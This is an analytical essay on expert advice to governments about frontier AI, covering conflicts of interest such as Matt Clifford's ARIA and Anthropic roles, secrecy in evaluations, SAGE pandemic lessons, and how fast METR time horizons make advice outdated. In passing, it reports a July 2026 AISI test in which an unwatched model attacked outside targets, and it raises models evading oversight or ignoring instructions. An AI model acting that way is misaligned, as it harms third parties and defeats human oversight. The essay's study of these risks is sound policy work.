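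This has mattered more since October, when the White House task force asked PCAST for a report on AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, says the report will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". So Zuckerberg and Brin will advise on how to control models like those their own companies sell. Google, Meta and Nvidia, which each have someone on PCAST, have also signed the administration's AI accord, under which companies promise to monitor their models. PCAST could still write a good report, especially if it asks outside researchers for help, but a finding that companies need little regulation would be hard to trust.

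### The security route

Trump's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", gives the security services a leading role. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, which would take it to mid-February 2027.

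Clayton's office coordinates the American intelligence agencies, so unlike a panel of professors, he can ask them what they know about foreign governments' use of AI and tell the President directly. The task force is also supposed to hear from outsiders, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers alongside AI companies.

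But an intelligence director serves the President. If the task force found that the administration's policy was making AI more dangerous, Clayton would have to tell the President, who made the policy and can dismiss him. A similar worry has come up about the American testing centre, once called CAISI and now CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent part of the Commerce Department. Reporting to the White House could get test results to the President faster, but it could also make it easier for political staff to influence which results the public sees.

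Britain has kept the jobs more separate. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so it can use secret intelligence when it writes public advice. It does not lead AI policy, but other bodies rely on it, as AISI did when making its tests safer after the July incident.

The UK also has a Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, who connects the security agencies with outside science and technology. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) can discuss matters with this colleague that an open committee can't. A scientist, Patrick Vallance, chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, so an intelligence chief does not decide how much weight ministers give to secret evidence. This arrangement seems safer than the American one, though probably slower when security is the main issue.

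### What secrecy gains and what it costs

People share information more willingly when it will be kept secret. Anthropic let METR see material that it would not have shown a competitor. An intelligence agency can safely tell a minister the details of an attack, but publishing them may show the attackers how they were caught. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, it makes sense to tell the people who can fix it before telling everyone else.

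The drawback of secret advice is that few people can check the evidence. Scientists normally publish their methods so that others, including strangers, can look for mistakes. Only people who are given access can criticise secret advice, and they may know each other well and share the same assumptions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British intelligence agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons. Outside scientists could not examine most of the evidence, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

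METR's study shows that redaction does the most harm where evidence is open to interpretation. Outside readers can see that the main estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and can argue about why. They can't do this with the redacted evidence, which was most of what METR found informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so more readers would have been especially useful there.

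A statement after the meeting on 3 December raises the same problem. In it, the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that recent cryptography discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages, so there are good reasons not to publish the details of a possible weakness. The assessment may well be right, but independent cryptographers can't judge it without seeing the reasons for it, and the government and the companies would both prefer people not to panic.

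METR found a partial solution. Its agreement with Anthropic let it say when the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but they know how much of the conclusion depends on it. Intelligence agencies could do something similar for parliamentary committees without revealing their sources.

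Governments could also give security clearance to a second group of experts and ask them to look for mistakes in the first group's work. This would need more cleared AI specialists, and many of the best researchers may be foreign citizens or unwilling to work in secret.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Clifford's career shows how hard it can be to separate company knowledge from company interests. He was the adviser whose warning about deadly AI threats MPs raised with Angela McLean in 2023. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. He wrote the government's AI action plan and stopped being the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2025.

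On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford was joining as managing director for international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA. The Stack, a technology news site, reported him as saying that no single actor should make the decisions that will shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

This was a problem because ARIA funds a lot of AI research, and its chair could hear about valuable ideas before they became public and influence which subjects the agency funds. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported, citing the news site Sifted, that ARIA also had a commercial licence with Anthropic, alongside other AI providers.

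The government had known for a month that Clifford intended to take the job. Officials learned of it on 31 July, according to McDonald (2026), the science minister's letter to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. They assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and decided they could manage it. In August they agreed measures with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from gaining an advantage from what he learned at ARIA.

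Anthropic defended the arrangement by saying that ARIA's executives decided on procurement and on spending for individual programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). It also told Sifted that Clifford took no part in the agency's commercial talks with the company, which ARIA's executives conducted with outside lawyers.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, was not persuaded. On 4 September she wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described Clifford's new job as "a global lobbying role" and said that keeping both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked four questions:

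- How had the government made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence?
- What assessment had it made before letting Clifford keep the post?
- What would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information, even by accident?
- Could a conflict ever be too serious to manage through recusal, meaning that the person stays out of the relevant decisions?

Clifford decided to resign two days later. He announced it on 7 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

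In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), a letter to the business secretary, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee asked what criteria officials had used and whether they had considered how the arrangement would look to the public. The committee wanted the government to publish its assessment, and complained that it had not heard about the resignation from the department it scrutinises.

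The government replied to Onwurah on 18 September. It said Clifford would remain in charge of ARIA until 6 November, under more detailed rules, while the department began looking for a successor. He had to stay out of any decision that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly. He also could not use his position to raise the company's profile or help it raise money, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with it during that time. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the rules.

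The reply gave dates and described what Clifford could not do, but it did not include the assessment or answer the question about when recusal is not enough. McDonald expressed confidence in the measures and asked officials to consider how to strengthen the department's process, without saying what was wrong with it.

Onwurah still seems to have been right about the conflict, although no public evidence shows that Clifford favoured Anthropic or passed on anything confidential. Recusal works well for a single decision, such as whether to buy a licence, but badly when much of an organisation's work involves AI, because the chair must either miss many of its most important discussions or take part in some that affect his employer. The fortnightly reports could show when Clifford had left a meeting, but not whether something he had learned there influenced a conversation at Anthropic.

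### Do the safeguards work?

Governments mainly use three safeguards: advisers declare their interests, stay out of certain decisions, or wait before moving between government and a company.

Clifford's declaration of his plans worked only once it became public. Officials knew about the plans for a month and decided they were manageable. MPs objected within two days of the announcement, and within four days he had decided to leave. Officials had considered what he might do, but MPs also cared about how the arrangement would look. A committee that knew in August could have objected before he took the job.

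Even publicly declaring a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. The psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran experiments in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A minister who knows that an adviser works for an AI company might likewise struggle to judge how much to discount the advice, so it helps to have someone without that interest in the same meeting.

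Recusal becomes impractical when companies' interests cover the whole subject. If every PCAST member with a stake in AI or chips stayed out of the report on AI risk, five of the 13 would remain: a physicist, two energy executives, the former head of a farming technology company and a founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. None is known mainly for work on AI. The White House chose most of the others for the businesses they run, so recusal would remove the people whose knowledge it wanted.

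Waiting periods make more sense for people leaving government than for people joining it. Someone who leaves a public body for an AI company may know the public body's plans and its other suppliers, and much of that information loses its value within a year. Clifford stopped being the Prime Minister's adviser at least eight months before he joined Anthropic, but he went there straight from ARIA.

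If someone moving from an AI company to government had to wait a year, much of the knowledge the government wanted could be out of date. AISI found that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. If that continues, they will have grown eightfold by the time the adviser starts. Strict rules on leaving government could also hurt recruitment. AISI already pays much less than AI companies, and a researcher might turn down a job at AISI if it meant a long wait before returning to industry.

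Who pays evaluators also matters. METR took no money from Anthropic, though it used free tokens from the company for its analysis. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, to place staff inside Anthropic. An evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

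The EU keeps employees of AI providers off its scientific panel, which protects the panel's independence but also shuts out people who know how the newest models work. Governments can recover some of that knowledge by questioning company researchers as witnesses who must answer truthfully, and leaving the conclusions to people who don't work for the company. They would learn most by questioning the researchers who run the tests, not only the chief executives and international affairs directors whom ministers usually meet.

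## What mix of technical, social and security knowledge advisers need

Tests can show what an AI model can do, but its effects after release depend largely on people who had no part in building it. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails does less damage where banks hold unusual payments for a day. If a model can do most of a bookkeeper's work, employers might cut thousands of jobs or none, depending on how they use the time it saves.

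If the risks of an AI model depend partly on how people use it, then economists, social scientists, nurses, teachers and ordinary users hold part of the evidence, and a minister who hears only from testers and AI companies will miss it. The Government Office for Science has accepted this in principle since 2023. Its *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the appendix to that year's summit paper, describes AI safety as a "socio-technical challenge" that technical measures alone cannot solve, and attributes a model's risks to both its capabilities and its use.

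### Why testers can't answer everything

Suppose a chatbot gives sound medical advice 95% of the time when a tester types in a full list of symptoms. If half of real patients leave out the most important symptom and get bad advice as a result, fewer than half of all patients get sound advice. Discovering that lower success rate requires someone to observe how patients use the chatbot. AISI's trials with volunteers partly address this problem, but each one covers a single kind of task.

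Two of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, also show how the same AI capabilities could have very different economic effects. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, about half of businesses adopt AI, people stay involved in most tasks and most workers' real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, most businesses adopt it and many use it to replace staff. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and the fall in spending cancels almost all the expected economic growth. The scenarios are hypothetical and aren't evidence, but GO-Science and the experts it consulted thought both were plausible. An adviser who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 therefore still couldn't tell the Treasury whether to expect strong growth.

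The Government Office for Science warned in 2023 that numerical forecasts of AI sometimes draw on a narrow pool of experts. They may also leave out the law, organisational culture and public acceptance of the technology.

### Why a narrow remit might be safer

People who can test frontier models are scarce, and a wide remit could leave too few of them for each subject. If AISI divided 100 technical staff equally between cyber misuse, jobs, dependence on chatbots and loss of control, each subject would get 25. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit, with 36 staff, would have nine for each. AISI could hire economists and psychologists instead of moving testers, but on the same budget it would test fewer models.

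Ministers might also hear about a security danger later if one committee had to agree on a single account of AI's effects on security and employment. AISI can find out within days that a model can take over a company network, but an effect on employment may take years to show up in official statistics. The International AI Safety Report's team chose a narrower remit for its 2026 edition.

Broad advice can also involve political judgments. A tester who reports that a safeguard took ten minutes to break is giving a measurement, but a panel that says AI companions are bad for young people has to decide what a good friendship is. Ministers and voters have as much right to a view on that as any expert.

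How serious these problems are depends on how mixed groups of experts work in practice. The UK has unusually good evidence on this from the pandemic, when SAGE had to combine many disciplines quickly.

### Who was in the room at SAGE

SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (November 2025) that SAGE had worked well and given high-quality scientific advice under intense pressure. She did not think it needed fundamental change.

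She was more critical of how SAGE found its experts. Patrick Vallance, then the GCSA, drew up the first list with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Vallance acknowledged that they tended to pick scientists they already knew of. Leon Danon, who sat on the epidemic modelling group, said modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group, and that this made its advice less robust. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science group, said nobody had time for a systematic search, and only people who could get away from their normal jobs could contribute much.

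SAGE covered a good range of fields, with sub-groups on behaviour, ethnicity, social care and the environment as well as modelling. But Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, described its links with the behavioural group as "non-existent initially". The same separation recurred in the 2022 mpox outbreak.

Closer links might have drawn attention to a weakness in the models. Modellers usually assumed that people's behaviour would stay constant unless the government introduced a new measure, but people often changed what they did without being told to. Neil Ferguson, one of the Imperial modellers, explained that few models try to predict such changes because researchers don't understand them well enough to quantify them. Behavioural scientists could therefore have warned ministers about the weakness, but they probably couldn't have supplied the numbers needed to correct it.

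Some mistakes had little to do with science. John Edmunds, another modeller, said his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it wasn't clear that ministers would accept anything so radical. The group needed someone from government to tell it which options were open, and adding more epidemiologists would not have solved that problem.

### The missing economists

Economics was the biggest gap. SAGE's job did not include the economic effects of the disease or of the measures against it, and the government set up no equivalent body for economics. Ministers relied mainly on the Treasury. Its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the Inquiry that it had no "ready-made tool kit" for a pandemic. The Treasury estimated some individual effects, such as how closing schools would affect parents' work, but it did not estimate how much a lockdown would reduce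 employment or economic activity, or what avoiding a lockdown would cost.

This made its advice hard to use. In September 2020 ministers were considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A briefing paper for the Chancellor called the economic impact "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse what would happen without the lockdown. Suppose, for illustration, that output would fall by 10% with a lockdown and by 7% without one, because frightened people would stay at home anyway. The lockdown would then cost 3% of output, but a minister who had seen only the first figure would think it cost 10%. By late October the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, was writing "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

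Lombardelli had a fair defence, since the Treasury didn't know how the virus would spread or how people would react, and both would affect the economy. But the Treasury never used SAGE's behavioural scientists, who might have helped it predict how people would react. Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise of its own. Hallett concluded that this confidence was misplaced.

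An exchange in January 2021 suggests that having experts from different disciplines in the same government is not enough to combine their knowledge. Scientists had built a very simple epidemic model to teach departments how infections spread, and the Treasury modified it. Angela McLean, who then co-chaired the modelling group, worried that officials would use the modified version to make decisions. She had already found serious flaws in another Treasury model and complained of the department's "inability to spot egregious errors". In Collins and Evans's terms, she thought the economists lacked interactional expertise in epidemiology, though epidemiologists might have had as much trouble with a model of the economy.

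Scotland tried harder to combine the evidence. From April 2020 its government used a "four harms" framework, which considered economic and social harm alongside harm to health. But the First Minister's chief of staff, Elizabeth Lloyd, said teams didn't always seem to hear each other. Scotland's scientific advisory group also had no specialist in health economics or ethics, and nobody who directly represented the people most at risk. In its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government listed a failure to take the impact on vulnerable people and children seriously enough.

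### Does a wider group prevent groupthink?

The Inquiry's first report, on preparations before 2020, found a lot of groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Advisory groups lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, and ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion, as The Independent reported. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry* (2024) says the Inquiry called groupthink a "systemic flaw" in the UK's response. Hallett criticised SAGE less in the second report, perhaps because planners before 2020 had no real outbreak to prove their assumptions wrong.

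Adding more disciplines helps only if the new advisers disagree with the existing ones and ministers hear about the disagreement. An economist and a computer scientist who have read the same reports about AI may overlook the same things. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in SAGE's modelling group, complained that SAGE paid too little attention to minority views. SAGE's minutes usually gave a single position and left out dissent, so ministers who read only the minutes could not tell how many experts disagreed.

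Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, gave the best argument for SAGE seeking a common position. He said that a Prime Minister given several opinions would just ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view. Hallett broadly agreed that SAGE should keep doing this, but she wanted it to say how confident the group was and explain what caused the uncertainty.

The Inquiry's evidence suggests that seeking broader advice adds only a short delay. Medley estimated that reaching a common position took "at most two calendar days" longer. If infections double every three days, they grow by almost 60% in that time. If AI capability doubles every four months, as AISI found for cyber skills, it grows by about 1%. Two extra days are therefore acceptable when a wide group is advising on how to regulate a model, but not when it is advising on how to stop an attack that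 has already started.

However, that estimate applies to experts who were already meeting regularly. Assembling a new group takes longer. The Welsh government's socio-economic group, for example, was not set up until 23 July 2020, six months after SAGE first met. A group can also grow too big for proper debate. Whitty warned that including every possible interest would have made SAGE "impossibly large" and left less time for members to challenge each other.

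SAGE dealt with some of this by separating participants, who debated the evidence, from observers, who listened and could ask questions. An advisory group on AI could do the same. Officials from the health or education department could observe a discussion of a new model's cyber capabilities without slowing it down, then participate fully when the subject was chatbots.

### Which lessons apply to AI

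Hallett recommended that GO-Science keep a register of experts for a wide range of emergencies and refresh it through open calls for applications. This advice to recruit early applies very well to AI, because an AI emergency would require security engineers, psychologists, economists and people who run hospitals or power networks, and it would be hard to find all of them at short notice.

The warning about economics also applies to AI, though the government is better prepared than it was in 2020. It has a Future of Work Unit, a team drawn from several departments, and GO-Science said in June 2026 that an AI Economics Institute was forthcoming. But the Treasury also believed in 2020 that it had the necessary skills. The new bodies should publish some estimates before a crisis, so that outside economists can find mistakes in time to correct them.

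Testers of AI models face the same difficulty as the modellers who treated behaviour as fixed. The testers choose a task, a set of tools and a way of prompting the model, but users keep finding other ways to use it. A test that was accurate when it was run can be a poor guide to what people will do with the model six months later.

Which experts the public sees also matters. Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. McLean thought it made matters worse that scientists stood beside the ministers and nobody represented other kinds of evidence. If AISI's results were the only published advice on a new model, ministers could similarly claim to be following the tests when they had made a choice about jobs or trade.

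SAGE could draw on hundreds of scientists, but far fewer people can test a frontier model. Moving one tester onto a broad committee therefore removes a larger share of the people who can do the work than moving one epidemiologist out of several hundred.

Many decisions about AI are also easier to separate than those about a lockdown, which affected health, schools and the economy at once. Ministers considering a lockdown badly needed one account that covered everything. Hallett even wanted the government to work towards a single model of the disease and the economy, which Lombardelli considered unworkable. With AI, the government can tell companies to fix their software this week and decide about children's use of chatbots next year, so ministers mostly don't need a single committee to cover all of its effects.

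SAGE was also temporary, and many of its members worked unpaid. Advice on AI has no obvious end date, so a broad group would need proper funding or its members would gradually stop attending.

### Who helped GO-Science with its scenarios

In its 2026 report, GO-Science named 16 outside experts who reviewed drafts or gave advice. It listed their employers but not their fields, so the table groups them by the subject of their best-known work, or by their employer's subject if they are less well known.

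| Field | Experts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI and computer science | Shane Legg, Mike Wooldridge, Francesca Rossi, Nigel Shadbolt, Jose Hernandez-Orallo | 5 |
| Economics and work | Diane Coyle, Anton Korinek, Sam Manning, Danny Buerkli | 4 |
| AI policy and long-term risk | Hamish Hobbs, Jessica Montgomery, Rhea Subramanya, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | 4 |
| Other science and engineering | Andy Cooper, Mark Enzer | 2 |
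| Security | Megan Hughes | 1 |

Some of these people could go in more than one row, but that wouldn't change the general picture. Computer scientists make up less than a third of the list, and economists are well represented. Nobody on the list works for a hospital, a school, a trade union or a consumer group, and none seems to be mainly a psychologist or sociologist.

Eight of the 16 have university posts, counting the two at the Cambridge-based Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Six of those eight are at Oxford or Cambridge. This looks a lot like what Danon saw in the modelling group, probably for the same reason, which is that busy officials ask people they have heard of.

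Thirteen departments and agencies joined the workshops. Four run or oversee public services (health, education, justice and transport), three deal mainly with the economy or energy (the Treasury, business and energy), and three with defence, policing or foreign affairs. The others were the science department, AISI and the Cabinet Office. The officials who attended may have included social researchers.

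The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs job centres and pays unemployment benefits, is missing from the list. This is strange, because job losses are one of the exercise's six main uncertainties. The National Cyber Security Centre is also missing, although GO-Science used its published assessment of AI and cyber threats.

The UN panel was designed to include people from a wide range of backgrounds, and it has a journalist as co-chair and members from civil society. The US President's science council is much narrower, with mostly business leaders as members.

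Such counts show who was invited but don't measure influence. One economist who rewrites a chapter has more influence than four who each email a few comments.

### What the scenarios leave out

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios have a "deliberately techno-political framing". It advises officials interested in AI's effects on society to do more work on job satisfaction, job quality, loneliness, inequality, and education and training. It also says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI.

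The scenario stories do touch on these subjects. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and become less motivated to form real relationships. But none of the six scales measures this, so officials can't vary the level of dependence to see how it would affect their plans. GO-Science breaks its six uncertainties into 28 smaller ones. Eight concern capability, including computing power and data. Only one covers "societal impacts", and another covers public opinion.

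GO-Science had a practical reason to keep the list short, since adding social effects as a seventh five-point scale would multiply the possible combinations by five. It says the narrower framing makes the scenarios better for testing policies. This approach is reasonable for scenarios that every department has to share, provided departments add the missing parts themselves.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios by interviewing clinicians, regulators, academics and others, then revising the stories based on their answers. It considered patients' experience, the workforce and fairness in each future. This brought in people who know how hospitals work when their knowledge was useful, and GO-Science did not have to include them in the original workshops.

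But the department narrowed the exercise in another way, by assuming that AI would be highly capable and dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which progress slows. A plan to train fewer radiologists would therefore never be tested against the future in which public opposition keeps AI out of many hospitals. Consulting more kinds of expert did not prevent this gap, because the department had made its assumption before the interviews began.

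### One new model, four questions

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. Early tests suggest that it is good at hacking, can do much of the work in an office and sometimes ignores instructions. People who try it talk to it for hours. Ministers would need to know very different things about each of these findings.

| Question | What ministers need to know | Who could tell them | Bodies with some of these people |
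|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | What it can break into, who would use it that way, how quickly defenders can respond | Testers, intelligence analysts, operators of essential services | AISI, National Cyber Security Centre |
| Jobs | Which tasks it does reliably, what employers will do with the time saved | Testers, labour economists, employers, unions | Future of Work Unit, Treasury |
| Dependence on chatbots | Who uses it heavily, and whether it makes them worse off | Psychologists, clinicians, teachers, families, the company | Health and education departments, UN panel |
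| Loss of control | Whether it evades oversight, what it can reach, who can shut it down | Testers, company researchers, security engineers, emergency planners | AISI, METR, the EU's scientific panel |

The government is best prepared for the cyber question. AISI can measure what the model does, the National Cyber Security Centre knows who might attack and how to defend against them, and the two organisations already work together. Both would still need to ask hospitals and power companies how long they take to install a fix, since one that takes six months is little help against an attack next week. An economist would add little in the first few days.

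Testers need help predicting how a model will affect jobs, because the effect depends on demand as well as on what the model can do. If a model takes over 40% of the work in a service that employs 100 people, and demand doesn't change, 40 people lose their jobs. But the service also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. If demand rises by two-thirds, all 100 people are still needed, and if it doubles, employers need 120.

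Better testing would make the 40% more precise. If the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 45%, employers would need between 55 and 65 people with demand unchanged. Uncertainty about demand matters far more, because it changes the number needed from 60 to 120. For this question, a month of an economist's time could be more useful than another month of tests. The calculation is crude because it leaves out wages and the time firms take to reorganise, but those are also questions for an economist.

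Dependence on chatbots is the hardest question to assign to one kind of expert. Testers can check whether a model flatters people or discourages them from ending a conversation, but this doesn't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. Psychologists could find out by asking a random selection of heavy users to cut down for a few months and comparing them with the rest. The company would have to share its records of who uses the model and for how long.

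No body that advises British ministers on frontier AI has the main job of studying how chatbots affect people. The health and education departments can reach doctors and teachers, and the UN panel has looked at child safety, but somebody would have to organise the research. A behavioural science group like the one in SAGE would be a good start, as long as it met the people who test the models. It should also include heavy chatbot users, who may notice effects that researchers wouldn't think to ask about.

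Loss of control is mainly a technical question, and AISI, METR and the EU panel all have people who understand it. But the July 2026 incident in AISI's own tests also had an ordinary human cause, because nobody was watching while the model attacked outside targets. People who run nuclear plants or air traffic control have long experience of keeping staff alert around systems that rarely fail. Emergency planners matter too. In 2024 McLean could not tell peers who had the power to stop a government use of AI that was going wrong, and more model testing would not have helped with that question.

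The right mix of expertise seems to depend on the question, though the evidence for this comes mostly from one pandemic and from reasoning about what each question requires. Testers and security specialists should do the largest share of the work on cyber misuse and loss of control. Economists should lead on jobs and psychologists on dependence on AI, with testers telling them what the model can do.

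This also removes most of the worry about diluting technical skill. AISI doesn't need to employ the economists and psychologists, so its testers can keep testing and can warn a minister without waiting for anyone else's agreement. But somebody has to decide which experts each question needs. In the pandemic, departments often sent requests straight to SAGE's sub-groups, some with what one chair called "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought a central office should have sorted them from the start. GO-Science could do that for AI, because it already works with every department and sending a question to the right people takes much less technical knowledge than answering it.

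## Whether advice can keep up with new models

Even the right mix of experts is little help to a minister if their advice describes models that companies have already replaced. Advice lag is the time between gathering evidence and getting advice based on it to the person who decides. In that time, advisers have to analyse results, write a draft, send it to reviewers, deal with the comments and get someone senior to approve the text. These steps usually improve the advice, but AI companies keep releasing models in the meantime.

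### How far models move during a delay

The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, developed by METR, the evaluator that worked inside Anthropic. METR estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks would take a human expert, then tests which ones a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

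In its June 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) cited METR time horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is roughly a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months.

At that rate, the horizon doubles nearly four times during the twelve months a report takes to produce. If the evidence showed that models could do an hour's work when it was collected, the newest model can do about 15 hours' work by the time a minister reads the report. If the report took only one month, the newest model could do an hour and a quarter's work.

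### How reliable is the three-month figure?

The three-month doubling time comes from only two data points, and the second, 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is very uncertain. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". A true figure of 5 hours would mean the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, or less than tenfold growth in a year, while 66 hours would mean it doubled every 2.3 months, or about 37-fold growth.

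A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than a line drawn between two. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's current estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. On that trend, the horizon becomes about 7 times as long, or somewhere between 5 and 11 times, while advisers write a twelve-month report. This is probably the best figure for an adviser to use.

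In the evidence section of its June 2026 report, GO-Science still uses METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, which is inconsistent with the 4-minute and 12-hour figures in the introduction. At that rate, a horizon of 4 minutes would have reached only about 39 minutes by February 2026. An official who turned straight to the evidence section would think AI was improving much more slowly than one who read the introduction would.

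The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes during different delays, using each of these doubling times.

| Advice lag | Doubling every 3 months (the two figures GO-Science cites) | Doubling every 4.2 months (METR's current fit) | Doubling every 7 months (METR's older estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
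| 12 months | 15 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 58 | 19 | 5.9 |

Even on the slowest estimate of growth, the models described in a year-old report have less than a third of the time horizon of current models. The International AI Safety Report's team therefore had good reason to add updates between annual editions.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a one-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of about a minute on these tasks. An adviser who quoted the software figure to a minister planning to automate benefit forms could be badly wrong, even if the figure was recent.

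METR (2026) also described its expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models can do almost all of it. The estimates then depend more on how the analyst treats the few remaining failures. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one statistical mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to 12. According to Metavert, reviewers also threw out at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

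As of October 2026, METR's page had no time horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the best measure of how quickly advice goes out of date was several months behind.

Nobody knows whether the trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the website GreaterWrong, puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can't expand it as fast. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is evidence against a slowdown.

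Advice on who owns the leading companies or how hospitals buy software may last for years. Statements about what models can't do go out of date fastest, such as AISI's remark that models struggled with realistic, multi-stage cyber attacks. Advisers could date each such statement and name the test result that would make them withdraw it.

### The first scenarios

GO-Science had its first scenarios ready by November 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. METR's current trend implies that the time horizon became about 16 times longer over those 17 months. Even at the older pace of doubling every seven months, it would have grown more than fivefold.

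But ministers and officials didn't have to wait for publication. Permanent secretaries were already using the scenarios in November 2023, so for them the advice lag was probably a few months at most. People outside central government, such as councils, hospital managers and companies, did have to wait, as did most of the researchers who might have found mistakes. A government can act quickly on unpublished advice, but fewer people can notice if it is wrong.

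Part of the first set of scenarios soon went out of date. GO-Science's lowest outcome for AI capability in 2030 was a gradually improving system that only responded to requests, but by June 2026 GO-Science was already describing a shift from "passive chatbots into increasingly autonomous agents". GO-Science had warned that this could happen, and the other parts of the scenarios, such as competition between countries, have aged better.

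### How the 2026 scenarios have done so far

The second edition came out on 15 June 2026. Its METR figure was then about four months old, so if METR's trend held, the true horizon had roughly doubled since. A four-month lag is a big improvement on 17 months, but some of the edition has still become outdated in under half a year.

In the two slowest scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". GO-Science defines the lowest capability score as AI that supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Credit for the method is disputed. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games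 Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

It is hard to call that weak at novel insight. A defender of the scenarios could reply that a computer can check a mathematical proof, and GO-Science always expected AI to do best where answers can be checked automatically. The proofs are much weaker evidence of whether AI can negotiate a treaty or decide what a department should do next. That is a fair defence of most of Slow Burn, but not of the claim about breakthroughs, which GO-Science made about science in general.

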